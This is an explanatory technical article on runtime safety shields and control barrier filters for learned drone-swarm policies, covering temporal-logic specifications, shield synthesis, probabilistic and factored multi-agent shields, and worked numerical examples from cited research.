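# Formal safety shields for learned drone-swarm policies

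## Learned swarm policies and the idea of a runtime shield

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that work together on one task while each steers itself. Engineers can write the steering rules by hand, but many research teams now train a neural network instead. The network flies simulated drones while a learning algorithm scores the flights and adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights), until the network flies well enough to be used on real aircraft. The trained function, which maps what a drone observes to its next action, is called a policy. A safety shield is a separate program between the policy and the drone's motors. It checks every proposed action against a written rule, such as a ban on entering a certain area, and blocks or replaces any action that would lead to a breach, without changing the network.

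The case for a runtime shield is that nobody can work out a trained policy's rules by inspecting its weights, and that the training reward discourages accidents but does not rule them out.

### Several learners in one world

The usual mathematical model here is the Markov game. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, define it by a set of agents, a set of states S, a set of actions Aⁱ for each agent i, a transition function P, a reward function Rⁱ for each agent and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For drones, a state includes each drone's position and velocity, along with the obstacles. At each time step, all the drones act at once, producing a joint action a = (a¹, …, aⁿ). P(s, a, s′) is the probability that joint action a turns state s into state s′. Each agent then receives its reward, and training searches for the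 policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ.

P takes the joint action as its input, which distinguishes a team from a collection of single drones. In an example from ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, a blue and an orange agent share a grid, and each can move left, move right or stay, which makes nine joint actions. When orange is in the cell just to the right of blue, three of the nine cause a collision: blue stays while orange moves left, blue moves right while orange stays, or the two move towards each other. Whether orange can safely move left therefore depends on what blue does at the same time. The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of drones. With five actions each, four drones have 625 joint actions and ten have almost ten million.

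Rewards can be individual or shared. A shared reward makes the game cooperative, since each drone gains from whatever its teammates achieve. Real drones also cannot observe the full state. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) takes as standard for cooperative teams a version of the problem in which each agent receives only its own observations, and its local policy maps the history of those observations to an action.

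That limit need not apply during training. A simulator holds the whole state, so the learning algorithm can use information that no single drone will have in flight, such as the true state, the other agents' policies and an estimate of how well the whole team is doing. After training, each drone acts on its own observations. This arrangement is called centralised training with decentralised execution. It often uses two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy and takes only local observations. The critic takes the global state, sometimes with the joint action, and estimates future reward. The algorithm uses that estimate to improve the actor, and the critic is not used in flight. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the arrangement the dominant one in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), which trains several policies together by trial, error and reward.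 Amato writes that he knows of no formal definition of centralised training with decentralised execution.

### A pursuit team, and why its policy is opaque

In *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two to four drones to catch another one. The pursuers fly at up to 0.8 metres per second among obstacles in a circular arena with a 9-metre radius. They capture the evader if one of them comes within 1.4 metres of it in 30 seconds or less.

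Each pursuer's network receives two grids of 120 by 6 cells around the drone ten times a second. One grid encodes how near obstacles are, as measured by the drone's lidar (a laser range scanner). The other encodes the evader's predicted path as an attraction and the teammates' predicted paths as a repulsion. The pursuers radio their positions and velocities to each other for this purpose. The network also receives twelve numbers describing the drone's own attitude, motion and last command. It turns these 1,452 inputs into a velocity command in the horizontal plane. All the pursuers run copies of one network, trained with a shared reward and a critic that had access to the global state.

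Two pursuers captured an evader up to twice their speed in 94 to 100 per cent of simulated runs, with 150 runs per condition. At 2 metres per second and with six obstacles, the capture rate was 91.7 per cent for two pursuers, 91.5 for three and 89.8 for four, while the average capture time fell from 12.5 seconds to 10.3. Larger teams may succeed slightly less often because they have more drones that can hit something, but this can't be confirmed from the published figures, which count collisions, escapes and timeouts together as failures. The same policy also flew outdoors, with two pursuers and one evader, using onboard lidar and computers, but the pursuers got the evader's position from a shared estimate instead of detecting it themselves.

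Li and colleagues describe the policy's behavior in tactical terms, based on plots of the drones' paths. The pair closes in a pincer, the team corners a faster evader against the edge of the arena, and four pursuers spread wider than three. The reward included a term for surrounding the evader, so the pincer is not very surprising, but it had no term for using the boundary as a trap.

Researchers call such a policy opaque. Anyone with its weights can repeat the arithmetic that turns an observation into a command, but the weights contain no explicit rule, such as "do not pass between a teammate and a wall", that a person could check or an officer could approve. This is true even of small policies, such as the one in *LEARN* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which was built for teams of palm-sized quadrotors (drones with four rotors) and runs on a single-core chip with 192 kilobytes of memory.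 The paper plots how much weight the network placed on neighbours and on obstacles as the drones crossed a cluttered space. The plots show which inputs counted at a given moment, but not what the drone will do next. Oddly, they also show that an obstacle within sensor range did not by itself make the network weight its obstacle inputs more heavily.

The evidence about a learned policy is mostly a sample of its behaviour. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports one of the best records for a learned drone-team policy, with no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes using local sensing and one to three drones at a time. If the episodes were independent, the true collision rate could still be as high as 3/1,800, or about one in 600 episodes, at 95 per cent confidence. This bound applies only to conditions like those tested. When Gadipudi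 and colleagues put policies trained with three drones into teams of twenty, 3.3 per cent of episodes in randomly drawn layouts had a collision.

### Why a penalty does not forbid

An obvious way to reduce collisions is to penalize them during training. Li and colleagues used one penalty for getting close to obstacles and another for colliding.

Take a drone that has to cross a field. It earns 20 points for arriving and loses 1 point for every second of flight. A collision costs it C points but, to keep the sums short, does not end the flight. The short route, through a gap, takes 10 seconds and brings a collision with probability p. A detour takes 15 seconds and carries no risk. The expected scores are:

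short route: 20 − 10 − pC = 10 − pC

detour: 20 − 15 = 5

Training that maximises the expected score favours the short route whenever pC is less than 5. With C = 100 and a 2 per cent risk in the gap, the short route scores 8, so the best policy flies through the gap and hits something once in fifty flights on average. Raising C to 1,000 lowers the score for the same gap to −10, which makes the detour better. But at that penalty a gap with a 0.2 per cent risk still scores 8, so the drone flies through it. The tolerated risk is 5/C, which shrinks as C grows but is above zero for any finite C.

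Very large penalties also cause problems. Suppose gusts of wind make the detour risky too, with a 1 per cent chance of a crash. At C = 1,000 the detour scores −5, so a drone that can stay on the ground for zero points does best by never taking off.

The calculation assumes that training finds the best policy, which it seldom does, and it leaves out the training period itself. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues note that agents have to try unsafe actions to learn the penalties for them. In simulations by Chiu and colleagues, eight drones had to swap sides through a field of obstacles. With an ordinary reward, 26 per cent of the drones collided with a teammate. Adding penalties derived from a barrier filter, a program that computes the nearest safe command, cut this to 10 per cent and raised the share of runs in which all eight arrived unharmed from 14 to 48 per cent. With 24 drones, however, the policy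 trained with these penalties brought the whole team through in only 6 per cent of runs.

Some methods drop the penalty and train under a constraint. Gadipudi and colleagues observe that constrained reinforcement learning typically bounds the expected total of some cost, which again permits occasional breaches. In *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, So and colleagues (2026) instead require their distance and position limits to hold at every step. They trained on teams of three to five simulated drones with a load slung between them, and flew up to six real ones. Their proof of safety in continuous flight assumes that the learned policy already respects slightly tightened limits from one decision to the next, so it holds only if training has produced that behaviour.

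### Rules that a program can check

A different approach starts from the rule. A specification is a rule in a formal language that a program can check against a sequence of states and actions. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues write theirs in linear temporal logic (LTL), a common choice for safety-critical systems. LTL starts from statements that are true or false at each time step. Let *zone* mean "the drone is inside the keep-out zone" and *goal* mean "the drone is at its destination". To the ordinary "and", "or" and "not" (¬), LTL adds operators over time: □ for always, ◇ for eventually, ○ for at the next step, and U for until. The rule for the keep-out zone is then

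□ ¬zone

which reads: always, not inside the keep-out zone. This is a safety property, a rule of the form "this never happens". If a drone breaks it, a finite piece of the flight log proves the breach, namely the log up to the moment of entry. The formula ◇ goal is a liveness property, a rule of the form "this eventually happens". No finite log can refute it, because a drone that has circled for an hour might still arrive.

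The everyday wording of a requirement does not always show whether it is a safety or a liveness property. "Reach the goal within 30 seconds" is a safety property, even though it sounds like a demand for progress, because a log that runs to second 31 shows whether the drone met the deadline. The formula ¬zone U cleared, "stay out of the zone until clearance comes", combines safety and liveness, because the standard meaning of U also requires that clearance eventually comes.

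A program that can only block or replace actions can enforce □ ¬zone if it acts before the breach. A drone flying at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop, so a check at the boundary would come too late. The program therefore needs a model of how the drone and its surroundings move, as well as the rule. But blocking alone cannot make a drone arrive. For example, a program that keeps the whole swarm on the ground satisfies □ ¬zone forever, although no drone reaches its destination.

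### Two wrappers, and two ways to use a shield

The term "wrapper" covers two kinds of program. A shield works on discrete actions, such as moves in a grid. Engineers compute it from the specification and a model of the environment, and during operation it permits or replaces the policy's actions. A barrier filter works on continuous commands, such as velocities or thrusts. At each step it solves a small optimisation problem to find the command closest to the proposed one that keeps the drone within a safe set. The pursuit policy of Li and colleagues outputs continuous velocities, so a barrier filter would fit it directly. To shield it, engineers would first have to reduce the commands to a discrete set, perhaps eight headings and a hover.

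A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. Suppose a network assigns probability 0.5 to a left turn, 0.3 to straight ahead and 0.2 to a right turn, and the keep-out zone lies to the left. Masking removes the left turn before the choice and rescales the rest, so the drone goes straight with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4. Replacement corrects an unsafe action after the network chooses it. If the shield substitutes straight ahead for a left turn, the drone goes straight with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. Both methods keep the drone out of the zone, but masking also preserves the relative probabilities of the safe actions. However, masking needs access to the network's output before the choice. Replacement needs only the chosen action, so it also works with a policy whose internals the user cannot access.

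ElSayed-Aly and colleagues use replacement and require the shield to correct only joint actions that would break the safety rule, changing as few agents' actions as possible. In their grid, when blue stays and orange moves left, the shield makes orange stay too and penalizes it for the attempt. But if the cell to blue's left is free, the shield could instead move blue left and let orange move as it chose, which also changes only one action. Both corrections satisfy the safety rule, so the shield's design determines which agent gives way.

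Shields are attractive for opaque policies because their guarantees do not depend on the policy's weights. If the model is right and the drone carries out the command, the rule holds whether the network is good, bad or tampered with. The first question for a learned swarm is how much a shield can guarantee about a policy nobody can read, since the guarantee covers only the written rule. The second is what happens to the team when the shield blocks one drone's action. Suppose two of Li and colleagues' pursuers are closing a pincer and a shield halts one of them at the edge of a keep-out zone. The other pursuer's network predicts its teammate's path from the velocity it receives by radio, so its input now shows a partner standing still in the middle of an attack. Training without a shield may rarely have produced that input, and the rule □ ¬zone does not determine how the second drone responds.

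## 2015–2021: Shields computed from a written rule, first for one agent and then for a team

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) uses an algorithm to work out how early a shield must step in to prevent a breach. The paper deals with digital hardware, where a design can be too large to verify or can come from a supplier who keeps the source code secret. The algorithm leaves the design unchanged and generates a shield, a small extra component that reads the design's inputs and outputs and corrects an output only when it would break one of a few critical rules. Because the algorithm doesn't use the design's internals, the shield works with any design, and a certifier has to examine only the shield or the program that generates it. In 2017, researchers applied the same argument to learned policies.

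### From a rule to an automaton

Bloem and colleagues explain the method with a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may be complicated, but the two roads must never have green together, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. A lookup table can enforce the first two rules, because each concerns a single moment. The third needs memory, because whether an output is legal depends on which road had green just before.

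An automaton, a machine with a finite number of states, provides the memory by updating its state with each new input and output. The one for the traffic light has states for green on the highway, green on the farm road, and red on both, plus an error state that every forbidden step leads to. A controller obeys the rules as long as the automaton stays out of the error state. Known algorithms can turn any safety property in LTL into such an automaton. The keep-out rule □ ¬zone needs one state besides the error state, while "no entry before clearance" needs two because the automaton has to record whether clearance has come.

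### A game against the wind

An automaton of the rule detects a breach only when it happens. To act earlier, the algorithm also needs a model of what can happen next. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) added one to build shields for learned policies. The model is a second automaton, which lists the observations that can follow each action. It can be coarse. For example, a shield for a keep-out zone needs the drone's position and speed, but not the camera image, the mission or the reward. But the model must include everything that can really happen.

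Say a drone is flying down a corridor towards a keep-out zone. Its state is its distance from the zone, in cells, and its speed, from 0 to 3 cells per time step. At each step the policy can raise the speed by one, lower it by one or keep it. The drone then moves at the new speed, and if it is moving, a tailwind may carry it one cell further. The model includes both outcomes as possible but assigns them no probabilities.

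The algorithm treats this as a game between two players. One player, the system, picks the drone's action, and the other, the environment, picks any outcome that the model permits. The system loses if the drone ever enters the zone. Wind is not really an opponent, of course, but a strategy that beats every possible sequence of gusts also works when the gusts come by chance. Each state of the game pairs a state of the rule's automaton with a state of the model. Let W₀ be the set of all game states outside the zone. The algorithm then shrinks this set round by round:

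Wₖ₊₁ = the states in Wₖ from which some action keeps the drone in Wₖ, whatever the environment does

A drone at speed 3 can brake only to speed 2, and with a tailwind it still covers three cells. The first round therefore removes every state with speed 3 and a distance of 3 or less from the zone. For the same reason, it removes the states with speed 2 and a distance of 2 or less. A drone at speed 1 can stop at once, so the round removes no states at that speed. The second round removes the states with speed 3 and a distance of 4 or 5, because after braking, a tailwind can leave the drone 1 or 2 cells away at speed 2, and the first round has already removed those states. The third round removes nothing, so the algorithm stops. It always stops because the number of states is finite and every round before the last removes at least one.

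The states that remain form the winning region. The shield permits an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in that region. This determines the distance limits, so nobody had to write them by hand. At speed 2 and 5 cells from the zone, the drone may only brake. At 6 cells it may also hold its speed, but it may not accelerate to 3 until it has at least 10 cells in front of it.

Alshiekh and colleagues' running example, a water tank, works the same way. The tank holds 100 litres, loses up to 1 litre a second, and gains 1 to 2 litres a second while its valve is open. The rules forbid overflowing and running dry, and require each valve setting to last at least three seconds. The rule's automaton has six ordinary states for counting the seconds, and the model has a hundred, one for each litre. Adding one state for a lost game and one for a game already won gives 602 states. The computed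 shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could raise the level from 93 to 99. When the tank runs low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres.

On a calm day, the drone 5 cells from the zone could have safely held its speed, but the shield would still have made it brake. Alshiekh and colleagues call their shield minimally interfering relative to the model. They prove that for every action the shield blocks, the model allows some world in which that action would leave a chance of a breach that no later behaviour could remove. A vaguer model allows more such worlds, so the shield blocks more actions.

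### Why the policy drops out, and what the proof needs instead

The proof of safety is a short induction. The drone starts in the winning region, which contains no breach of the rule. From any state in the region, at least one action keeps the drone there whatever the environment does, so the shield always has an action to permit. The shield permits only actions that keep the drone in the region, so the drone never breaches the rule, whichever permitted actions the policy chooses.

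The proof does need four other things:

- The model has to cover everything the world can do. A gust that carries the drone two extra cells breaks the proof.
- The rule has to be the one people meant. The shield will enforce a zone drawn 50 metres off just as strictly.
- The shield has to read the true state. If the drone is two cells closer than its navigation system reports, the shield may hold the speed where it should have braked.
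- The flight has to begin inside the winning region. Switching the shield on at speed 3, four cells from the zone, is too late.

In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, the system only has to succeed in worlds that the model describes. An observation that contradicts the model therefore counts as a win for the system, and every state after it also counts as winning. A shield that follows the construction literally then permits every action for the rest of the flight. An engineer could program a more cautious response, such as landing, but the theory does not provide one.

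In the 2018 conference version of the paper, Alshiekh and colleagues shielded learners in five small simulated worlds. In two grid worlds, robots had to visit marked regions in order without hitting a wall or, in the larger grid, a moving opponent. A car with eight distance sensors had to drive clockwise round a block. The other two worlds were the water tank and a version of Pac-Man on an 18-by-5 grid. The Pac-Man shield took the longest to compute, at just under 7 seconds on a desktop computer. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed. The shielded Pac-Man cleared the maze from the first episode. In the water tank, learners found the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one.

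The absence of crashes follows from the theorem, so it mostly confirms that the software was correct. The grid-world models were exact, so the experiments did not test the assumption most likely to fail outdoors, that the model is accurate. The computing times are more informative. They depend on the size of the rule and the model but not the size of the network, so a shield can be practical for a policy that nobody could verify directly.

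Alshiekh and colleagues let the learner submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield took the first safe one. In the grid with the moving opponent, only the learner that offered three ranked actions and received no penalty for corrected ones found the best route. The shield has to stay on after training whether or not corrected actions are penalized, because nothing ensures that the finished policy will propose only safe actions.

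### Rules that allow a small risk

Real wind has no hard upper limit. If the model includes every conceivable gust, nearly every action could end in the zone, so a shield that tolerates no risk blocks nearly everything. Several research groups therefore replace "never" with "with probability at most ν", which weakens the guarantee more than one might expect.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem for Markov decision processes (MDPs), the single-agent counterpart of the Markov game. One of its examples can be adapted to a drone that has to fly through a final gap, where it crashes with probability 10 per cent. Before the gap, the drone can take two optional shortcuts, each with a further 10 per cent risk. Its total risk is 10 per cent with no shortcut, 19 per cent with one and 27.1 per cent with both. If the limit is 20 per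 cent, the drone may take either shortcut but not both, so a shield at the second has to take account of what the drone did at the first. The δ-shield, a popular earlier design, ignores earlier choices. It compares the risk of the proposed action with that of the safest action in the current state and blocks the proposal if the ratio is too high. The ratio is the same at both shortcuts, so a δ-shield permits both or neither.

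Memory does not solve everything. Suppose a gust carries the drone left or right with equal probability, and on each side the policy can choose a safe path or one that ends in a certain crash. The limit is 50 per cent. A policy that crashes only on the left meets the limit, and so does one that crashes only on the right. A policy that crashes on both sides does not. Now the drone has drifted left and the network proposes the fatal path. Whether the proposal belongs to an acceptable policy depends on what the network would have done on the right, and on this flight the drone never went there. If the shield blocks the proposal, it interferes with a policy that meets the limit. If it permits fatal proposals on both sides, the risk can reach 100 per cent. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1 there is a five-state model in which no shield can both guarantee the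 limit and leave every acceptable policy untouched. (One could run the network on the other branch to find out, but then the shield would depend on the policy, which it was designed to avoid.)

Heck and colleagues avoid this by fixing in advance what the shield permits. For example, it can permit the fatal path on the left and always block it on the right, which keeps the total risk within 50 per cent for any policy. They call a shield saturated when, like this one, it cannot permit anything more without breaking the limit. They prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no algorithm that computes it directly. Instead, they build up to it from flight logs, adding one permitted choice at a time and checking the worst case after each addition. They can update the shield only between flights. Otherwise a flight that drifted left would add the fatal path on the left, a flight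 that drifted right would add the one on the right, and the total risk would have no limit.

The probabilities in such a model usually come from data, which adds a second kind of uncertainty. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of one number. The ranges are wide enough to contain the true model with a stated confidence, and the shield guards against the worst case within them. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also learns the model and likewise guarantees, at a given confidence, that the rule holds with at least the required probability. If the required limit is a 1 per cent risk at 95 per cent confidence, the 1 per cent applies to each flight separately. The remaining 5 per cent applies to the data set, and an unrepresentative data set affects every drone that carries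 the shield.

*Robust Shielding* also claims, under assumptions, that its shield admits every safe policy of the learned model. This appears to conflict with the theorem of Heck and colleagues, but the two may be compatible if the policy has to supply more than its next action. For example, the shield in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) works in an enlarged space of states and actions, which may slow learning. In a larger space, a policy could specify how much of its risk it reserves for each branch.

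Risk-limited shields also need a fallback, because the drone can end up by chance in a state where no action meets the limit. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) normally permits an action if it leaves a high enough chance of staying safe for a fixed number of steps. If no action qualifies, it permits the safest action available and any that come close to it. This is probably sensible, but it means the shield has no fixed limit on risk in the most dangerous states.

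### Repairing the rule when the model fails

When a model's assumptions turn out to be false, a shield can also be left with two rules that it cannot satisfy together. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, test this with a standard example, a mine pump that has to run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because running it could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together, but when they do, every action breaks a rule.

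When an observation contradicts one of its assumptions, the system pauses the learned agent, and a logic-learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened. A second program then checks whether any strategy can still satisfy the rules. If none can, the learning program weakens the rules too, and the system computes a new shield. A person can read the changes. For the mine, the repaired rule is that the pump runs when the water is high and there is no methane.

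Georgescu and colleagues also want the goal to stay within reach, which an ordinary safety shield does not ensure. For the mine, the goal is that high water always clears eventually, a liveness property. The check showed that no strategy could achieve this if methane might stay forever, so the researchers assumed that methane-free spells of two steps keep recurring. Under that assumption, the winning region contains only states from which the water can still clear, and the shield blocks actions that would lead out of it. For a drone that must eventually return to its charging pad, such a shield would block flying so far that the battery could not get it back. It would not make the drone turn back, so the drone could hover within range of the pad until its reserve was nearly gone without breaking any rule. Georgescu and colleagues state that liveness remains achievable but that the shield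 does not enforce it.

The researchers trained agents under the original assumptions and then tested them in conditions that violated one of them. In the mine, an agent with a fixed shield for both pump rules complied in every training run but in none of the tests. With the repairing shield, it complied in every test but earned a slightly lower reward. The other test used the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine must not run out of oxygen. The researchers made the oxygen run down twice as fast below a certain level. Fixed shields computed from the old rate failed almost every time. The repairing shield kept the submarine supplied in every test and scored 59 points on average, compared with 76 for a shield computed beforehand from the right rate and about 20 for two methods that train under a constraint.

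Repairs are harder to use on aircraft because a drone keeps moving while the programs search for one, whereas the mine simulation can wait. Georgescu and colleagues note that the search can become a bottleneck for large specifications or frequent repairs. The procedure also chooses which rule to relax. That was harmless enough in the mine, where the ban on pumping when methane is present stayed intact, but a drone operator might well want to make that choice before take-off. All of this work concerns one agent, and the researchers list extending it to several as a longer-term goal.

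### One shield for a whole team

With several agents, the shield has to judge the joint action, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues carried the safety game over to that case in 2021. Their corridor has six cells, and the blue and orange agents each earn 10 points for reaching either end and lose 1 for a collision. The model ignores where the agents are and records only the distance d between them, counted as negative when blue is on the left. That is enough to detect a collision, and it reduces 36 pairs of positions to 11 distances. With blue's action written first, the specification is

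□ ¬( d = 0, or d = −1 with (stay, left), (right, left) or (right, stay), or the mirror image at d = 1 )

The shield's look-ahead comes from the game, as in the single-agent case. When one empty cell separates the agents, the specification does not mention the joint action (right, left), but the algorithm blocks it because both agents would move into that cell, making d = 0. When the agents are next to each other, the shield corrects (stay, left) to (stay, stay). Orange receives a 1-point penalty for the correction, and blue receives none because its action did not change.

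The requirement to change as few agents' actions as possible does not account for how much the shield changes each one. If the two agents are side by side and propose (right, left), halting both changes two actions, while reversing blue so that both move left changes only one. Under this criterion, the shield chooses the reversal where there is room, even though two brief hovers may well be less disruptive than one reversal for a pair of drones.

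The corridor is also simpler than real flight because its agents can always stay where they are. Every state in which they are apart is therefore in the winning region, and looking one step ahead is enough. For drones with momentum, the state would also have to include their speeds, as in the tailwind example, and the game is already large without them. On a grid of 81 cells with five actions per agent, the algorithm has to consider about 164,000 combinations of positions and actions for two agents, 66 million for three and about 27 billion for four.

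ElSayed-Aly and colleagues met this limit on four grid maps, where they could not compute a centralised shield for more than two agents. They tested two agents on these maps, each of which had to travel from start to target without colliding. The agents trained with CQ-learning, in which each agent learns on its own and takes the other into account only where conflicts occur. The table gives the average number of steps after 1,000 training episodes, with average collisions in brackets. The agents still took a random action 5 per cent of the time, which partly explains the collisions without a shield.

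| Map | Shortest possible | No shield | Centralised shield | Factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 8.7 (0.4) | 7.0 (0) | 7.3 (0) |
| Pentagon | 10 | 11.0 (0.2) | 12.1 (0) | 13.2 (0) |
| MIT | 18 | 42.9 (0.9) | 28.4 (0) | 30.0 (0) |
| SUNY | 10 | 14.0 (0.3) | 12.0 (0) | 14.0 (0) |

There were no collisions with either kind of shield. The centralised shield also shortened the routes on three of the maps, perhaps because it spared the learners some misleading experience. But on the MIT map, a simpler unshielded algorithm, in which each agent ignores the other as it learns, also had no collisions and needed only 20.8 steps. The shorter routes therefore reflect the behaviour of CQ-learning as well as the effect of the shield.

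ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also raised the collision penalty for unshielded agents on the same maps. The independent learners took longer routes and still did not become reliably collision-free. On two of the maps, they stopped pursuing their targets.

### One shield for each block of space

To handle more than two agents, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues divided the space among several shields instead of dividing the team. Each factored shield monitors one block of cells and whichever agents are in it at the time. In the corridor, one shield covers cells 1 to 3 and another covers cells 4 to 6. Each shield is computed in advance by solving a small game for a fixed maximum number of agents.

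The difficulty is at the borders between shields. Suppose blue stays in cell 3 while orange, in cell 4, tries to move left. The shield for cells 4 to 6 receives this as a request to leave, and the shield for cells 1 to 3 receives it as a request to join. The right-hand shield allows orange to leave, but the left-hand shield blocks it from joining because the two agents would collide in cell 3. A coordination step compares the two decisions and keeps orange in cell 4, because an agent may cross only if both shields allow it.

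This is safe only if the right-hand shield does not rely on orange leaving. If another agent tries to enter cell 4 at the same moment, the shield has to block it, since orange may still be there at the next step. Every game therefore includes the worst case, in which a neighbouring shield rejects a request to leave. This makes the combined shields safe but slows the agents down, because two agents following each other closely cannot cross a border together, whereas a centralised shield could let them. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest this delay as a reason factored shields sometimes led to less optimal policies. On the MIT map, agents with factored shields needed only slightly more steps than those with the centralised shield, but their average reward was 38 rather than 74.

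They then tested four agents in two navigation tasks, cross and antipodal, using MADDPG, an algorithm that trains with centralised information and executes locally. A centralised shield was infeasible, so they used factored shields that each covered a five-by-five block of positions. Total collisions over 20,000 training episodes averaged about 207 in the cross task and 14,419 in the antipodal task without shields, and zero in both with factored shields.

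In the cross task, rewards were similar with and without shields. In the antipodal task, the unshielded agents earned more. They averaged 0.7 collisions per episode, with a 1-point penalty for each, but the reward for getting close to the target evidently made up for the penalties. The shielded agents earned less partly because they had to obey a rule that the unshielded agents could break for a penalty. Waiting at borders may also have lowered their reward, but the experiment did not separate the two effects.

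ElSayed-Aly and colleagues drew the blocks by hand for each problem and left automatic division to future work. Each shield reads the positions and proposed actions of every agent in its block, and neighbouring shields have to compare outputs before any agent moves. Shields for drones that cannot communicate therefore need a different design. The navigation tasks were originally continuous, so the researchers restricted the agents to positions 0.1 units apart to represent the tasks as a finite game. The guarantee applies to moves between those positions, but not to the points a real drone passes through on the way.

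## 2017–2025: Barrier filters for drones that move continuously

A grid of positions and moves is a poor model of flight, because a real drone moves continuously and can fly at any velocity up to its limit. A finer grid is more accurate but soon becomes too large to compute with. Suppose engineers divide a 10-metre cube of air into 10-centimetre cells and record velocity along each of three axes in steps of 0.1 metres per second, from −1 to 1 metre per second. One drone then has a million possible positions and 9,261 possible velocities, or more than nine billion states, and the safety game for two drones has the square of that number.

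An engineer writes a function that measures how far a state is from a breach, and a barrier filter limits how fast that measure may fall. This method needs no grid or computed list of safe states.

### A limit on how fast the margin may shrink

The function, usually written h, is called a control barrier function. It is positive in safe states, zero at the edge and negative in a breach. For two drones that have to stay at least 2 metres apart, a simple choice is

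h = d − 2

where d is the distance between them in metres. The filter permits a command only if it meets the condition

ḣ ≥ −αh

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. When the drones are far apart, h is large and may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the rate at which it may fall also approaches zero. If h always falls at the maximum permitted rate, it follows the curve h(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero without reaching it. Any other permitted motion keeps h on or above that curve, so drones that start safe remain safe.

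Take two drones 3 metres apart, with α = 0.5 per second. Then h = 1 metre, and the distance may shrink by at most 0.5 metres per second. Each drone's policy proposes to fly at 1 metre per second straight towards the other, which gives a closing speed of 2. The filter looks for the speeds u₁ and u₂ nearest to the proposals that meet the condition:

minimise (u₁ − 1)² + (u₂ − 1)² subject to u₁ + u₂ ≤ 0.5

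This is a quadratic program, an optimisation with a squared objective and linear constraints, which standard software solves quickly. Here the solution is 0.25 metres per second for each drone. If the policies keep proposing 1 metre per second, the drones are 2.37 metres apart after two seconds, and by then the filter lets the gap shrink at only 0.18 metres per second.

With a single constraint, nobody needs to run an optimiser. Rahmadiansah (2026), in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments under Acceleration Limits*, gives the answer as a formula. If the constraint is a·u ≥ b and the proposed command u₀ breaks it, the filter outputs

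u = u₀ + a (b − a·u₀) / ‖a‖²

In the example, a = (−1, −1), b = −0.5 and u₀ = (1, 1), so the formula reduces each speed by 0.75. The correction acts only along the line between the two drones, so the filter would leave any sideways motion in their commands unchanged.

α determines when the filter intervenes. If two drones are closing at 2 metres per second, it first intervenes when they are 6 metres apart if α is 0.5, and 2.4 metres apart if α is 5. Later intervention is less intrusive but requires harder braking. A pair closing at the permitted limit must decelerate at α times its closing speed, which is 1 metre per second squared at 6 metres and 10 at 2.4 metres.

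A real filter also computes commands at intervals, and the drone holds each one until the next update. Gadipudi and colleagues prove that this preserves safety for drones that follow velocity commands exactly, as long as α multiplied by the time between updates is below 1. At ten updates a second and α = 0.5, h can shrink by at most 5 per cent per update, and it stays positive between updates.

A function h is a control barrier function only if, in every state in the safe set, at least one available command meets the condition. A shield's winning region has the same property, but an algorithm computes that region, while an engineer has to find h and prove that it qualifies. The proof is easy with velocity commands, because hovering keeps every distance constant and so always meets the condition.

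### One constraint for every pair

*Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2017) extended the method to teams. It gives every pair of robots its own barrier and constraint, so a team of twenty has 190 constraints. A single optimization program finds the commands for the whole team that satisfy these constraints and are closest to what the robots proposed. The program treats an obstacle as a robot it cannot control.

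A central program has to receive every robot's proposal and return a command before any robot can move. Wang and colleagues therefore also split each pair's constraint into two parts, one for each robot. Each robot solves a small program using the positions and velocities of the robots around it, but not their commands. The more agile robot takes the larger share of the constraint. For example, if one robot can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared and its neighbour at 1, the first takes three quarters. If both robots keep to their shares, the pair meets the original constraint, so the team's guarantee still holds.

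The split can restrict the drones more than the central program does. In the 3-metre example, the permitted closing speed is 0.5 metres per second, so an even split lets each drone approach at no more than 0.25. The table compares the two methods for three sets of proposals. Speeds are in metres per second, and a minus sign means flying away from the other drone.

| Proposed by A and B | Central program | Split constraint |
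|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.75 and −0.25 | 0.25 and 0 |
| 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 | 0.25 and −1 |

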